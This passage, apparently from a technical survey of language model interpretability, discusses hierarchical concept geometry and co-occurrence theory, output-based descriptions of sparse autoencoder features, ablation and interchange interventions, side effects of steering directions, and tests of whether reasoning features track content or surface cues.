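The post explains this with a vocabulary of six tokens, *a* to *f*, in six dimensions. Whitening makes their vectors perpendicular, and here each has length 1. Suppose someone declares that *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs" and that *a* is also a "lant", a kind of blegg. The blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is *a*. The blegg vector's dot product is 1/3 both with the lant vector and with itself, so the refinement from blegg to lant, which is the lant vector minus the blegg vector, is perpendicular to the blegg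 vector. (The post uses the sum instead of the average, which would make the dot product of the refinement with the blegg vector −2 instead of 0, but the rule for lengths requires the average.) The theorem therefore holds even for categories that mean nothing. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all their vectors perpendicular, but random vectors in its 2,048 dimensions have cosine similarities of only about ±0.02.

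In a reply, Kiho Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines and described new ones. When a random category replaced the true parent, the cosine similarity was far from zero, so high dimension alone does not explain the result. Shuffling the output vectors did not remove the right angles, because each child's words were still a subset of its parent's, as with the bleggs. The researchers then broke this link by estimating each category from a separate random 70% of its words. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

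Given this reply, the right angles do count as evidence, but they add little to the earlier result. When the parent and child vectors are estimated from different words, the right angle appears only if birds outside the animal sample still project to about 1 on the animal vector. The held-out words had already largely shown this. The simplices remain weak evidence, because almost any small set of points in a high-dimensional space forms one. A better test is whether words cluster at the correct corners, and Park concedes that in practice they scatter somewhat.

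### The same geometry from co-occurrence

The shuffled baseline shows that the geometry depends on how words relate to one another, but not on which relation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose that the relevant relation is how often words appear near each other in text. They measure the association between words *i* and *j* as

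M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j both occur within a short window of text. M is 0 if the words co-occur as often as chance predicts and 1 if they co-occur three times as often. For weak associations, M approximates log [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))], the quantity that Huh and colleagues expect image and language models to converge on. Earlier work showed that the word vectors of word2vec, a simple system from 2013, follow closely from the table of M values, and that the table's main axes become the main axes of the vectors.

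The theory needs one assumption about language, that on average M depends only on the number of steps between two words in WordNet and falls as that number grows. Nava and Wyart confirmed this in a large collection of text, where the average fell roughly exponentially:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

This gives 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two, 0.05 at three and 0.01 at four.

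Their main example is a tree with seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". An axis of the table is a list of weights, one per word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The weights 1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for the rest form one. The row for "bird" gives 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80 and the row for "fish" gives −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so its row gives 0. The axis has therefore kept its proportions and grown by a factor of 1.80, which is its strength. With the fitted curve, the four strongest axes are:

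| Axis | Organism | Plant | Flower | Tree | Animal | Bird | Fish | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.80 |

The first axis does not separate the branches, the second separates plants from animals, and the third and fourth separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Because the third and fourth are equally strong, any mixture of them is just as valid, and real data may show a mixture.

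Nava and Wyart prove two theorems for trees in which every branching point has two branches of the same shape. The first is that every axis can be chosen so that it either gives the same weight to all words at the same level, or contrasts the two branches below a single word and gives zero weight to all other words. This follows from the tree's symmetry, because swapping the two branches leaves all the distances unchanged.

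The second theorem shows that if association is always positive and falls with distance, the strongest axis gives all words the same sign. The leading contrast for a larger subtree is always at least as strong as the leading contrast for a smaller one. The main axes therefore split the taxonomy from coarse to fine, even though nothing in the system represents the relation "is a kind of".

To test this, they sampled up to 5,000 15-word trees from WordNet for each top word, leaving out words with several meanings. They compared the strongest axes of the real vectors with the predicted axes, treating the top *k* axes as a group because equally strong axes can mix. For both word2vec and Gemma 2B, the overlap was clearly higher than with shuffled labels, and this held for many kinds of top word, including "organism" and "cognition".

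They also built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' test for right angles. The refinements from parent to child were nearly at right angles to the parent, as in Gemma, while random parents gave clearly different values. The angles were not exactly 90° even without noise, so on this account real vectors satisfy the exact theorem only approximately.

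### Whether the geometry still reflects meaning

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Word2vec could use a taxonomy only to predict which words occur together, yet its vectors show the same pattern. If their conclusion is correct, researchers cannot infer from right angles in Gemma that the model has a mechanism for handling categories. In Harding's terms, the geometry is evidence that the model contains information about categories, but not that it uses that information.

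One can also accept the whole theory and still think the geometry reflects meaning. "Bird" and "fish" often occur together because people write about them in the same contexts, which they do partly because both are animals. Co-occurrence then carries information about categories into the vectors, much as light carries information about a dog into a camera. Explaining how the vectors came to be arranged this way also does not rule out that the model uses the arrangement, since adding the animal vector still makes animal words more likely.

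The second answer is right about information, but it doesn't establish which relation the vectors encode. "Dog" and "leash" also occur together, and a leash is not an animal. "Leash" should have a value near 0 on a vector for "animal", but a higher value on a vector for "things that come up in texts about animals". Park and colleagues compared animal words with random words, few of which are related to animals, so their test could not distinguish these two possibilities. Words like "leash", "kennel" and "veterinarian" would be a harder test.

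The theory covers only part of what a language model represents, because it applies to one fixed vector per word. Nava and Wyart say that extending it to the training of large models remains a challenge. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the vectors that words receive in context, using 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They report that co-occurrence statistics could not account for the similarities between models, and that these similarities collapsed when they scrambled the context. Nava and Wyart's evidence from Gemma concerns output vectors, which are the same in every context, so the two sets of results are compatible.

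### Concepts that need more than one dimension

A set of categories needs more than one direction. If mammals, birds, fish and reptiles sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, the differences among them span three dimensions. Along a single direction, they would lie in a row, with some closer together than others.

Nava and Wyart describe related work which found that continuous properties, such as a month's season or a city's location, instead produce smooth shapes such as circles and maps. Co-occurrence again explains these shapes. If the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle, the two strongest axes that distinguish the months are equally strong and place them on a circle. January might be at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). The direction that best separates January from July gives April and October the same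 value, and any other direction in the plane also gives some months from opposite seasons similar values.

The two coordinates of a month are not separate concepts, because they constrain each other: a month at 1 on the first axis must be at 0 on the second. Latitude and longitude are a less clear case. A city's latitude only weakly constrains its longitude, so researchers could reasonably count them as two one-dimensional features that together form a map.

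Even a change that seems simple may not correspond to one direction. Hu and colleagues placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in sentences that directed attention to something specific, such as the word's sensory properties. They then measured how each word's vector moved. If the change of sentence corresponded to one direction, all the vectors would move in parallel. The strongest single axis accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation in these movements, and the direction of movement varied more among words for abstract things than among words for concrete ones. The movements were partly aligned, typically lying 38° to 50° from their average direction, whereas unrelated movements would lie at about 90°. One vector can therefore approximate the effect of such a sentence, but it misses much of how each word's vector moves.

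## What a feature does, from weights and interventions

A description of the texts that activate a feature may not capture how the feature affects the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance and makes words about war more likely, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The activating texts alone would have suggested the label "business competition".

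The causes and effects of an SAE feature can differ because its causes depend on the encoder weights and its effects depend on the decoder direction. SAE training does not force the encoder weights and decoder direction to point the same way. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) found an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between them in a set of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, and much lower values in a set for Llama-3.1-8B.

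A feature can also respond very selectively to a concept and have little effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed ten features that each fired selectively on one first name. The three most selective, for "Sid", "Eve" and "Adam", had the three smallest effects, and the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With ten features, a correlation of this size could be chance, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Paulo and colleagues also found a negative correlation between several scores based on activating texts and a score based on intervention.

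### Removing units from image networks

Researchers tested the effects of single units before SAEs came into use. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, returned to network dissection with a network trained to classify 365 kinds of scene. They set chosen units in its last convolutional layer to zero and measured how accurately the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing gives 50%.

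The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four of the 512 units lowered that accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly changed (53.3% to 52.6%). When the researchers kept only those 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, although accuracy over all scenes fell to 2.1%. They had ranked the units on training images and measured accuracy on different ones, so a lucky selection of units does not explain the result.

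The experiment shows that the network uses these units to recognise ski resorts. The "snow" unit could still represent something else, such as white surfaces, because removing a unit that represents white surfaces would do similar damage.

Intervening on an image generator gives more direct evidence about a feature's content, because the effect appears in the picture. When Bau and colleagues removed 20 "tree" units from a network that generates pictures of churches, more than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 "door" units added doors in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky.

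### Predicting effects from the weights

Liu and Deng's method predicts a feature's role from the weights, without running the model on any text. A language model starts with an input vector for each token, and each layer adds something to it. The dot products of the final result with the tokens' output vectors, called logits, determine the next-token probabilities. For every token *t*, Liu and Deng therefore calculate two scores for feature *i*:

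input score = eᵢ · u(t)

output score = N(dᵢ) · γ(t)

Here eᵢ is the feature's list of encoder weights, dᵢ is the decoder direction, and u(t) and γ(t) are the token's input and output vectors. N is the rescaling the model applies just before the last step. A high input score means that the token tends to activate the feature, and a high output score means that the feature makes the token more likely.

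In a two-dimensional example, "market" might have the vector (0, 1) and "war" the vector (1, 0), both as inputs and as outputs. A feature with encoder weights (0, 1) and decoder direction (1, 0) then has an input score of 1 for "market" and 0 for "war". Its output scores, leaving out N, are 0 for "market" and 1 for "war".

One real feature, from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, has its highest output scores for "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled", "coldest", "cold", "refrigerated", "frozen", "freezing" and "Freezer". To count as semantic, a feature's top tokens must pass three tests:

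- **Spelling similarity.** The similarity of two tokens is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. All ten tokens begin with a space, which counts as a character, so the token for "freezing" has nine characters. It differs from the one for "freezer" by three edits, so the two score 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67, while "ice" and "freezer" score 0.25. Capital and small letters count as different. The average over the ten tokens is 0.315, above the cut-off of 0.195.
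- **Embedding similarity.** The average cosine similarity between the ten tokens' vectors is 0.424, above the cut-off of 0.332.
- **Low entropy.** A softmax turns the 100 highest scores into shares that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is 0 if one token gets everything and ln 100, or about 4.61, if all get the same. Here it is 0.084, below the cut-off of 0.550, because the top token's score is 10.56 higher than the tenth's, which makes its share nearly 40,000 times as large.

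Each cut-off is the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer pass each test. Liu and Deng then apply the same cut-offs to the other layers.

This definition of "semantic" is narrow. A feature whose top tokens include "Ex", "EX", "exh" and "exc" passes, although these tokens are similar only in spelling. A feature can also fail the tests and still be meaningful. One that promotes the names of capital cities could fail the spelling test, and one for irony may have no typical tokens at all.

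### How the share changes with depth

An average of 24.0% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests when measured by output scores. The share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Input scores gave a similar U-shaped curve.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the share measured by output scores rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while the share measured by input scores started very high and became negligible after the first third of the model. Early features thus mainly detect tokens the model has read, and late features mainly promote tokens it may write.

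Liu and Deng attribute this difference to Gemma-2 using the same token vectors at the input and the output, while Llama uses separate ones. This is plausible, since a direction that detects "ice" in Gemma can also promote "ice". But they compared only three models from two families, and different teams trained the SAEs, so other differences could contribute.

The averages mean little because they depend on the cut-offs. Moving all three cut-offs from the median to the most lenient setting tested raised the average for Gemma-2-9B to 50.5%, and the strictest setting lowered it to 10.0%. The shape of the curve was much more stable. For output scores, the rank correlation between settings was at least 0.95. For input scores, the entropy cut-offs lie between 4.598 and 4.605, almost at the maximum, so the entropy test only separates nearly flat distributions from slightly flatter ones.

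To check the classification, Liu and Deng showed Llama-3-70B each feature's top five tokens and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the sample included only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three. Features with mixed results would be harder to judge, so agreement over all features is probably lower.

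### Testing the predictions by ablation

A feature with coherent top tokens may not affect the output as predicted. Liu and Deng tested for the predicted effect by ablation, setting the feature's activation to zero while the model ran and leaving everything else at that layer unchanged. If the feature has activation zᵢ, this subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the layer's vector.

The researchers took up to 100 semantic features from each of 16 layers and ran the model on the text that activated each feature most strongly. They then ablated the feature and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. For comparison, they ablated a feature that had failed all three tests, fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length.

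The median change in the token's logit was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features, depending on the layer, and at most 0.13 for the others. If all other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.8 more than halves the token's odds. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

The output scores therefore predict real effects. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the researchers matched the lengths of the directions but not the activations. They tested each semantic feature where it fired most strongly, while its partner only had to be active there. Since ablation subtracts the activation times the direction, it may have removed much more for the semantic feature than for its partner. The test also doesn't validate the input scores, as Liu and Deng acknowledge, because ablating a feature doesn't show what caused it to fire.

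### Features that route attention

Some features mainly affect which tokens exchange information through a language model's attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes from the second token to the first. A feature that changes these vectors can have a large effect on the model without promoting any particular word.

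Liu and Deng multiply each decoder direction by the query weights and by the key weights of every head in the next layer. This gives each feature a query vector qᵢ and a key vector kᵢ, and the score

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √n

where n is the number of dimensions in the head. It predicts how strongly a token with feature *i* draws information from a token with feature *j*. A softmax over all possible *j* turns the scores into shares of attention.

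A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention goes to ten features. It counts as a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it, on average, more than 25% of their attention. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features were query specialists and 6% were key hubs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 10% and 1%. In Gemma, the numbers of both rose and fell every two layers, matching the model's alternation between heads that attend only to nearby text and heads that attend to all of it.

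Ablating a query specialist changed the attention pattern at its position far more than ablating a comparison feature did. The median ratio between the two changes was between 43 and 2,161, depending on the layer. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37, but the changes were small in absolute terms, at most about 0.3 percentage points of later tokens' attention. These comparisons also did not match the features' activations.

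A feature can both promote tokens and route attention. In Gemma, semantic features tended to have lower attention scores than other features, but in the early layers of Llama, some semantic features had higher scores. Recognising a token and passing that information on may be parts of the same function.

### Descriptions based on output

Researchers can also describe a feature in words by what it does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three kinds of evidence, giving each to a language model to summarise. The first was the usual set of texts that activate the feature most. The second was the tokens with the highest and lowest output scores, which take a single multiplication to compute. For the third, they held the feature at a high activation on 32 random passages and listed the tokens whose logits changed most.

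The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts while amplifying the feature and one for each of two random features. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

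For SAE features in Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those based on output scores and 54.9% for those based on measured logit changes. Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, for example, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for those based on output scores. Descriptions that combined the sources usually did best on both tests.

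The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of pairs, the description from the activating texts was similar to the one from the output scores. In 23%, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, as in the "war" example. In another 23%, the output description was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear connection.

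Output scores can help explain features that never seem to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that a public database listed as inactive and built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the main stream and 9% of those from another part of the layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one token, so some features may have seemed dead only because the original texts lacked the right input.

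Output scores work less well in the middle of a model, where many later layers can still transform what a feature contributes. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that neither activating texts nor output scores reliably describe a feature's effect there. It measures the effect in contexts where the feature already fires.

Token lists also split up longer names, so a layer's information about black holes may appear only as "black". In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) have the model complete such fragments, then rank the resulting phrases by how well they fit the activation vector. They tested five models, each on 2,400 prompts that hinted at an unstated concept. The better of two versions of the method ranked the right phrase in the top ten 54.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Swapping one concept's representation for another's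 also shifted the models' answers towards the new concept. However, the method interprets whole activation vectors rather than individual features.

### Interchange interventions

Ablation shows that a unit affects the output, but not which variable it encodes. An interchange intervention tests whether a unit encodes a particular variable by copying the unit's activation from one input to another. If it does, the output should change exactly as it would if only that variable had changed. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats the more common term "activation patching" as a synonym for "interchange intervention".

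Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such tests, give an example from arithmetic. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, and one unit stores whether to carry a 1. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on 17 + 25. The last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and save the unit's activation.
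3. Run it on 17 + 25 again, but replace the unit's activation with the saved one.
4. Work out what the school method gives for 17 + 25 if the carry is 0. The answer is 32.

The unit passes on this pair of inputs if the model also answers 32. An answer of 42 would mean the unit made no difference, and 77 would mean it transferred the other sum's whole answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model's answer matches the prediction. When this accuracy is high, researchers call the school method a causal abstraction of the model.

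The benchmark compares several choices of unit. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions that make the interventions succeed. For neurons (here, the entries of a layer's vector) and SAE features, the researchers learned which ones to copy. The simplest option copies the whole vector. The table gives the accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets.

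| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
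| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

SAE features did worse than neurons in every row, even though the researchers selected both with the same kind of training. The SAEs had not separated the information for these variables better than the neurons do. Mueller and colleagues found only weak evidence of a carried 1 in the model's addition. The model may add numbers in another way, or it may store the carry in a form that no set of directions captures.

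Half of the interventions on cities should leave the answer unchanged, for example when researchers copy a city's country but the question asks for its language. A method that changed nothing would therefore score about 50%, so 58% for "country" is a weak result. For this reason, *PLOT* (2026) reports cases where the answer should change separately from cases where it should not.

An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) examined the "language" variable from the city task and found interventions worked mainly between cities with the same language. Copying the activation from a French-speaking city to a Spanish-speaking one, the case that matters most, tended to fail.

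Later methods have improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial gains from nonlinear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) introduces a method that reached 80.1% on one variable in a task that involves completing sentences with the right name, compared with 79.0% for DAS and 77.2% for copying whole vectors. The method did worse than DAS on all six city comparisons.

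### Success through a side effect

Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or holding a feature at a high value, to push the output towards a concept. How well this works depends strongly on which features researchers choose. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features whose top tokens match their effect on the output steer much better than features whose top tokens match what activates them.

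Steering a model successfully with a direction does not show that the model normally uses that direction to produce the same behavior. Joshi and colleagues give the example of changing a model's activations to make it refuse requests. This shows that intervening at that point changes refusal on the prompts tested, not that the researchers have found the mechanism behind the model's own refusals.

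Even interchange interventions have this problem when they copy only part of a vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that copying the component along a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, which changes the output as if the concept had changed.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the output depends only on neuron 2. Switching from a negative film review to a positive one raises neuron 1 by 1 and leaves neuron 2 unchanged, so copying the whole activation vector from the positive review to the negative one doesn't change the output. Copying only the activation along the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two axes, does change it. The activation along this direction is 0.71 higher for the positive review, so copying it moves the vector by 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (0.5, 0.5). This raises neuron 2 by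 0.5, which switching reviews never does. The output changes because the direction mixes neuron 1, which responds to the review's sentiment, with neuron 2, which determines the output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that learned directions often have effects the network itself does not produce. They compared directions learned by DAS with copying the whole vector, across 90 tasks and 14 models. Just before the output, copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as switching to the other input. DAS directions there had a larger effect on almost all tasks, and in a small Qwen model judging film reviews the effect was three times as large.

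Copying one component of a vector can change the output more than copying the whole vector, because the rest of the vector can change the output in the opposite direction. If the output in the two-neuron example depended equally on both neurons, copying the whole vector would change it by 1. Copying only the component along the direction with the largest effect would change it by 1.21, and copying only the component at right angles to that direction would change it by −0.21. The larger effect does not make that direction a better representation of the review's sentiment, which varies only along the first axis.

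Most of the excess came from the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect of copying the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared.

Whether copying the whole vector is the right standard depends on the task. In the city task, copying is supposed to fail because it transfers the country, continent and language together, so DAS can do better by separating them. But when the aim is to reproduce the other input's answer, a direction that has a larger effect than the whole vector goes beyond what the network does with that input.

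## Telling surface wording from abstract content

When language models write out their reasoning, they often use words such as "wait", "but" and "therefore". A feature that fires on this text might track the reasoning or only the words. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with backtracking, or dropping one plan and trying another. The sentence "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without using the word "wait". "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word, but nobody is changing plans.

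A feature's level of abstraction is how much it depends on content in context rather than on particular tokens. This is separate from whether the concept it represents is abstract. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes abstract concepts, such as justice, as having no single perceptible referent. A feature that fires only on the word "justice" still has a low level of abstraction. A feature that fires on any description of a dog, with or without the word "dog", has a higher level, even though a dog is a concrete concept.

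### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Researchers usually look for reasoning features by contrast. They run a model on text that contains written-out reasoning and on ordinary text, then keep the features whose activations differ most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues treat the features found this way only as candidates. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

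- **Specificity.** It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **No reliance on cues.** It does not fire on text without reasoning just because the text contains phrases like "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Invariance.** Its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

The contrast method tests only specificity. To find candidates, the team compared reasoning text, made up of worked solutions to hard maths problems and worked answers to general questions, with a large collection of mostly web text. They cut the texts into passages of 64 tokens and recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between a feature's averages on the two kinds of text divided by the standard deviation. If a feature averages 3 on reasoning text and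 1 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2, d is 1.

The researchers took the top 100 features as candidates and repeated this for 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, across six models. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, conventionally a medium to large effect, so they were good reasoning features by the usual standard.

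### Inserting tokens into unrelated text

To test for reliance on cues, Ma and colleagues inserted the tokens that activate a feature most into text without reasoning:

1. Find the single tokens, pairs and triples on which the feature has the highest average activation in reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into ordinary passages. The researchers tried several strategies, such as putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the passage, replacing random words with them, or adding them together with the words that usually come before them.
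3. Calculate Cohen's d between the feature's activations on the altered passages and on the original ones.
4. Classify the feature by the strategy that had the largest effect.

| Class | Effect of the inserted tokens (d) |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant |

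Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes. The strongest class contained 23% to 66% of them in the main configurations. Thus, many features that separate reasoning from ordinary text very well also respond to a few words in text that contains no reasoning.

The upper end of the range includes some small effects. A d of 0.2 means that the average activation rose by only a fifth of a standard deviation, and taking the best of several strategies makes this easier to reach. A feature can also have a large d but activate more weakly than it does on reasoning text. If it barely activates on ordinary text, its activations there vary little, so a rise from 0 to 0.1 could give a d of 1 even if the feature reaches 10 on reasoning text. The test therefore shows that a cue is enough to raise the activation, but the cue may explain only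 part of the feature's usual activity.

### Searching for counterexamples

Features that pass this test may still depend on phrasing that a few inserted tokens don't reproduce. The researchers therefore examined up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration, 248 in total. For each feature, they gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro its top tokens and some passages that activate it, and the model generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects. The model then wrote two kinds of counterexample: text that fits the hypothesis but contains no reasoning, and paraphrases of strongly activating passages that keep the reasoning but change the vocabulary, syntax or style.

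Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning passage did. A paraphrase counted as one if it activated the feature less than 5% as strongly as that passage. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

The procedure rejected all 248 as reasoning features, 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out". Others responded to the formal style of textbook explanations, with phrases like "We are given".

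The cut-offs are strict, so these counterexamples are clear-cut. But a search with up to ten rounds can show only that a feature has exceptions, not how common they are. Perhaps few features of any kind would pass such a test. The neurons that Huang and colleagues tested had some of the best-scoring descriptions in GPT-2 XL, yet they fired on only 64% of the words that fitted those descriptions. Running the same search on features for simpler concepts, such as legal text, would show whether exceptions are unusually easy to find for reasoning features.

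Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three candidates in one layer of Gemma-3-12B and gave the model two sets of difficult questions. Accuracy never rose, and on one set it fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%. This is weak evidence either way, since amplifying a feature can damage a model's answers whatever the feature represents. Ma and colleagues do not treat steering as a reliable test, because a feature that only makes the word "wait" more likely could improve a model's answers by making it write more.

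Their conclusion applies only to individual SAE features chosen by contrast. It does not rule out that some features respond to both cues and reasoning, or that information about reasoning is spread over many features.

### Why sparsity favours fixed cues

The paper also gives a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up cues more easily than reasoning. It models the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as the sum of two parts:

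h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that looks the same every time, such as "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies between ways of expressing the reasoning, and b is the strength of g. The variation in g is spread evenly over m other directions, which are orthogonal to v₁ and to one another.

In this model, the SAE's dictionary already contains all of these directions, so any loss comes from the penalty on activations. If the penalty has weight λ, the best solution moves each activation towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue keeps an activation of a − λ/2. A typical entry of b g has size about b/√m, so more of these entries are set to zero as the number of directions grows.

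Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.4, so every activation shrinks by 0.2. The cue keeps 0.8. If the rest is spread over four directions, a typical entry is 0.5, and the SAE recovers about half of this part, measured by squared length. With 100 directions, a typical entry is only 0.1, and the SAE recovers about 1%. The theorem gives an upper limit on the squared length that the SAE recovers on average:

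b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

In the example, the limit is about 5% for 100 directions and less than 0.01% for 400. A second theorem covers SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of using a penalty. The share they recover also approaches zero as the number of directions grows.

The theorems depend on the assumption that only the cue stays the same from one piece of reasoning to the next. If a network had one direction that was active whenever it reasoned, that direction would behave like v₁ and the SAE would keep it. The theorems therefore explain how an SAE could miss reasoning, but they don't show that networks spread reasoning out in this way. Ma and colleagues present the analysis as motivation for their experiments and note that it leaves out most of what happens during SAE training.

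### Feature nonlocality

The insertion and paraphrase tests need a suitable set of texts, and the paraphrase test also needs a language model to write the paraphrases. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a metric that needs neither labels nor a judge. It measures how widely the influence on a feature is spread over the preceding text.

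Suppose a feature fires at position T with activation z. For each position t up to and including T, the method calculates how strongly z would respond to a small change in that token's input vector xₜ. This is the squared length of a gradient:

J(t) = ‖∂z/∂xₜ‖²

Dividing each value by the total turns the influences into shares that add up to 1:

p(t) = J(t) / [J(1) + J(2) + … + J(T)]

The nonlocality is the entropy of these shares, in bits:

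H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If one token has all the influence, its share is 1 and H is 0 bits, because log₂ 1 is 0. If eight tokens have equal influence, each share is 1/8, and H is 8 × (1/8) × 3 = 3 bits. If one token has half the influence and four others have an eighth each, H is 0.5 × 1 + 4 × (1/8) × 3 = 2 bits. Lin and colleagues usually average H over the 32 passages that activate the feature most. Each passage has 128 tokens, so the maximum is log₂ 128, or 7 bits.

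In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" has a nonlocality of 0.98 bits, as if about two tokens influenced it equally. A feature for expressions of uncertainty has a nonlocality of 5.09 bits, as if about 34 tokens influenced it equally.

A feature's description is a poor guide to its nonlocality. Another feature in the same layer is described as "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", which sounds much like the description of the uncertainty feature, but its nonlocality is only 1.44 bits. Lin and colleagues explain such differences with the example of beauty. One feature might fire on the word, while another might fire when a described scene is beautiful, which depends on the whole description.

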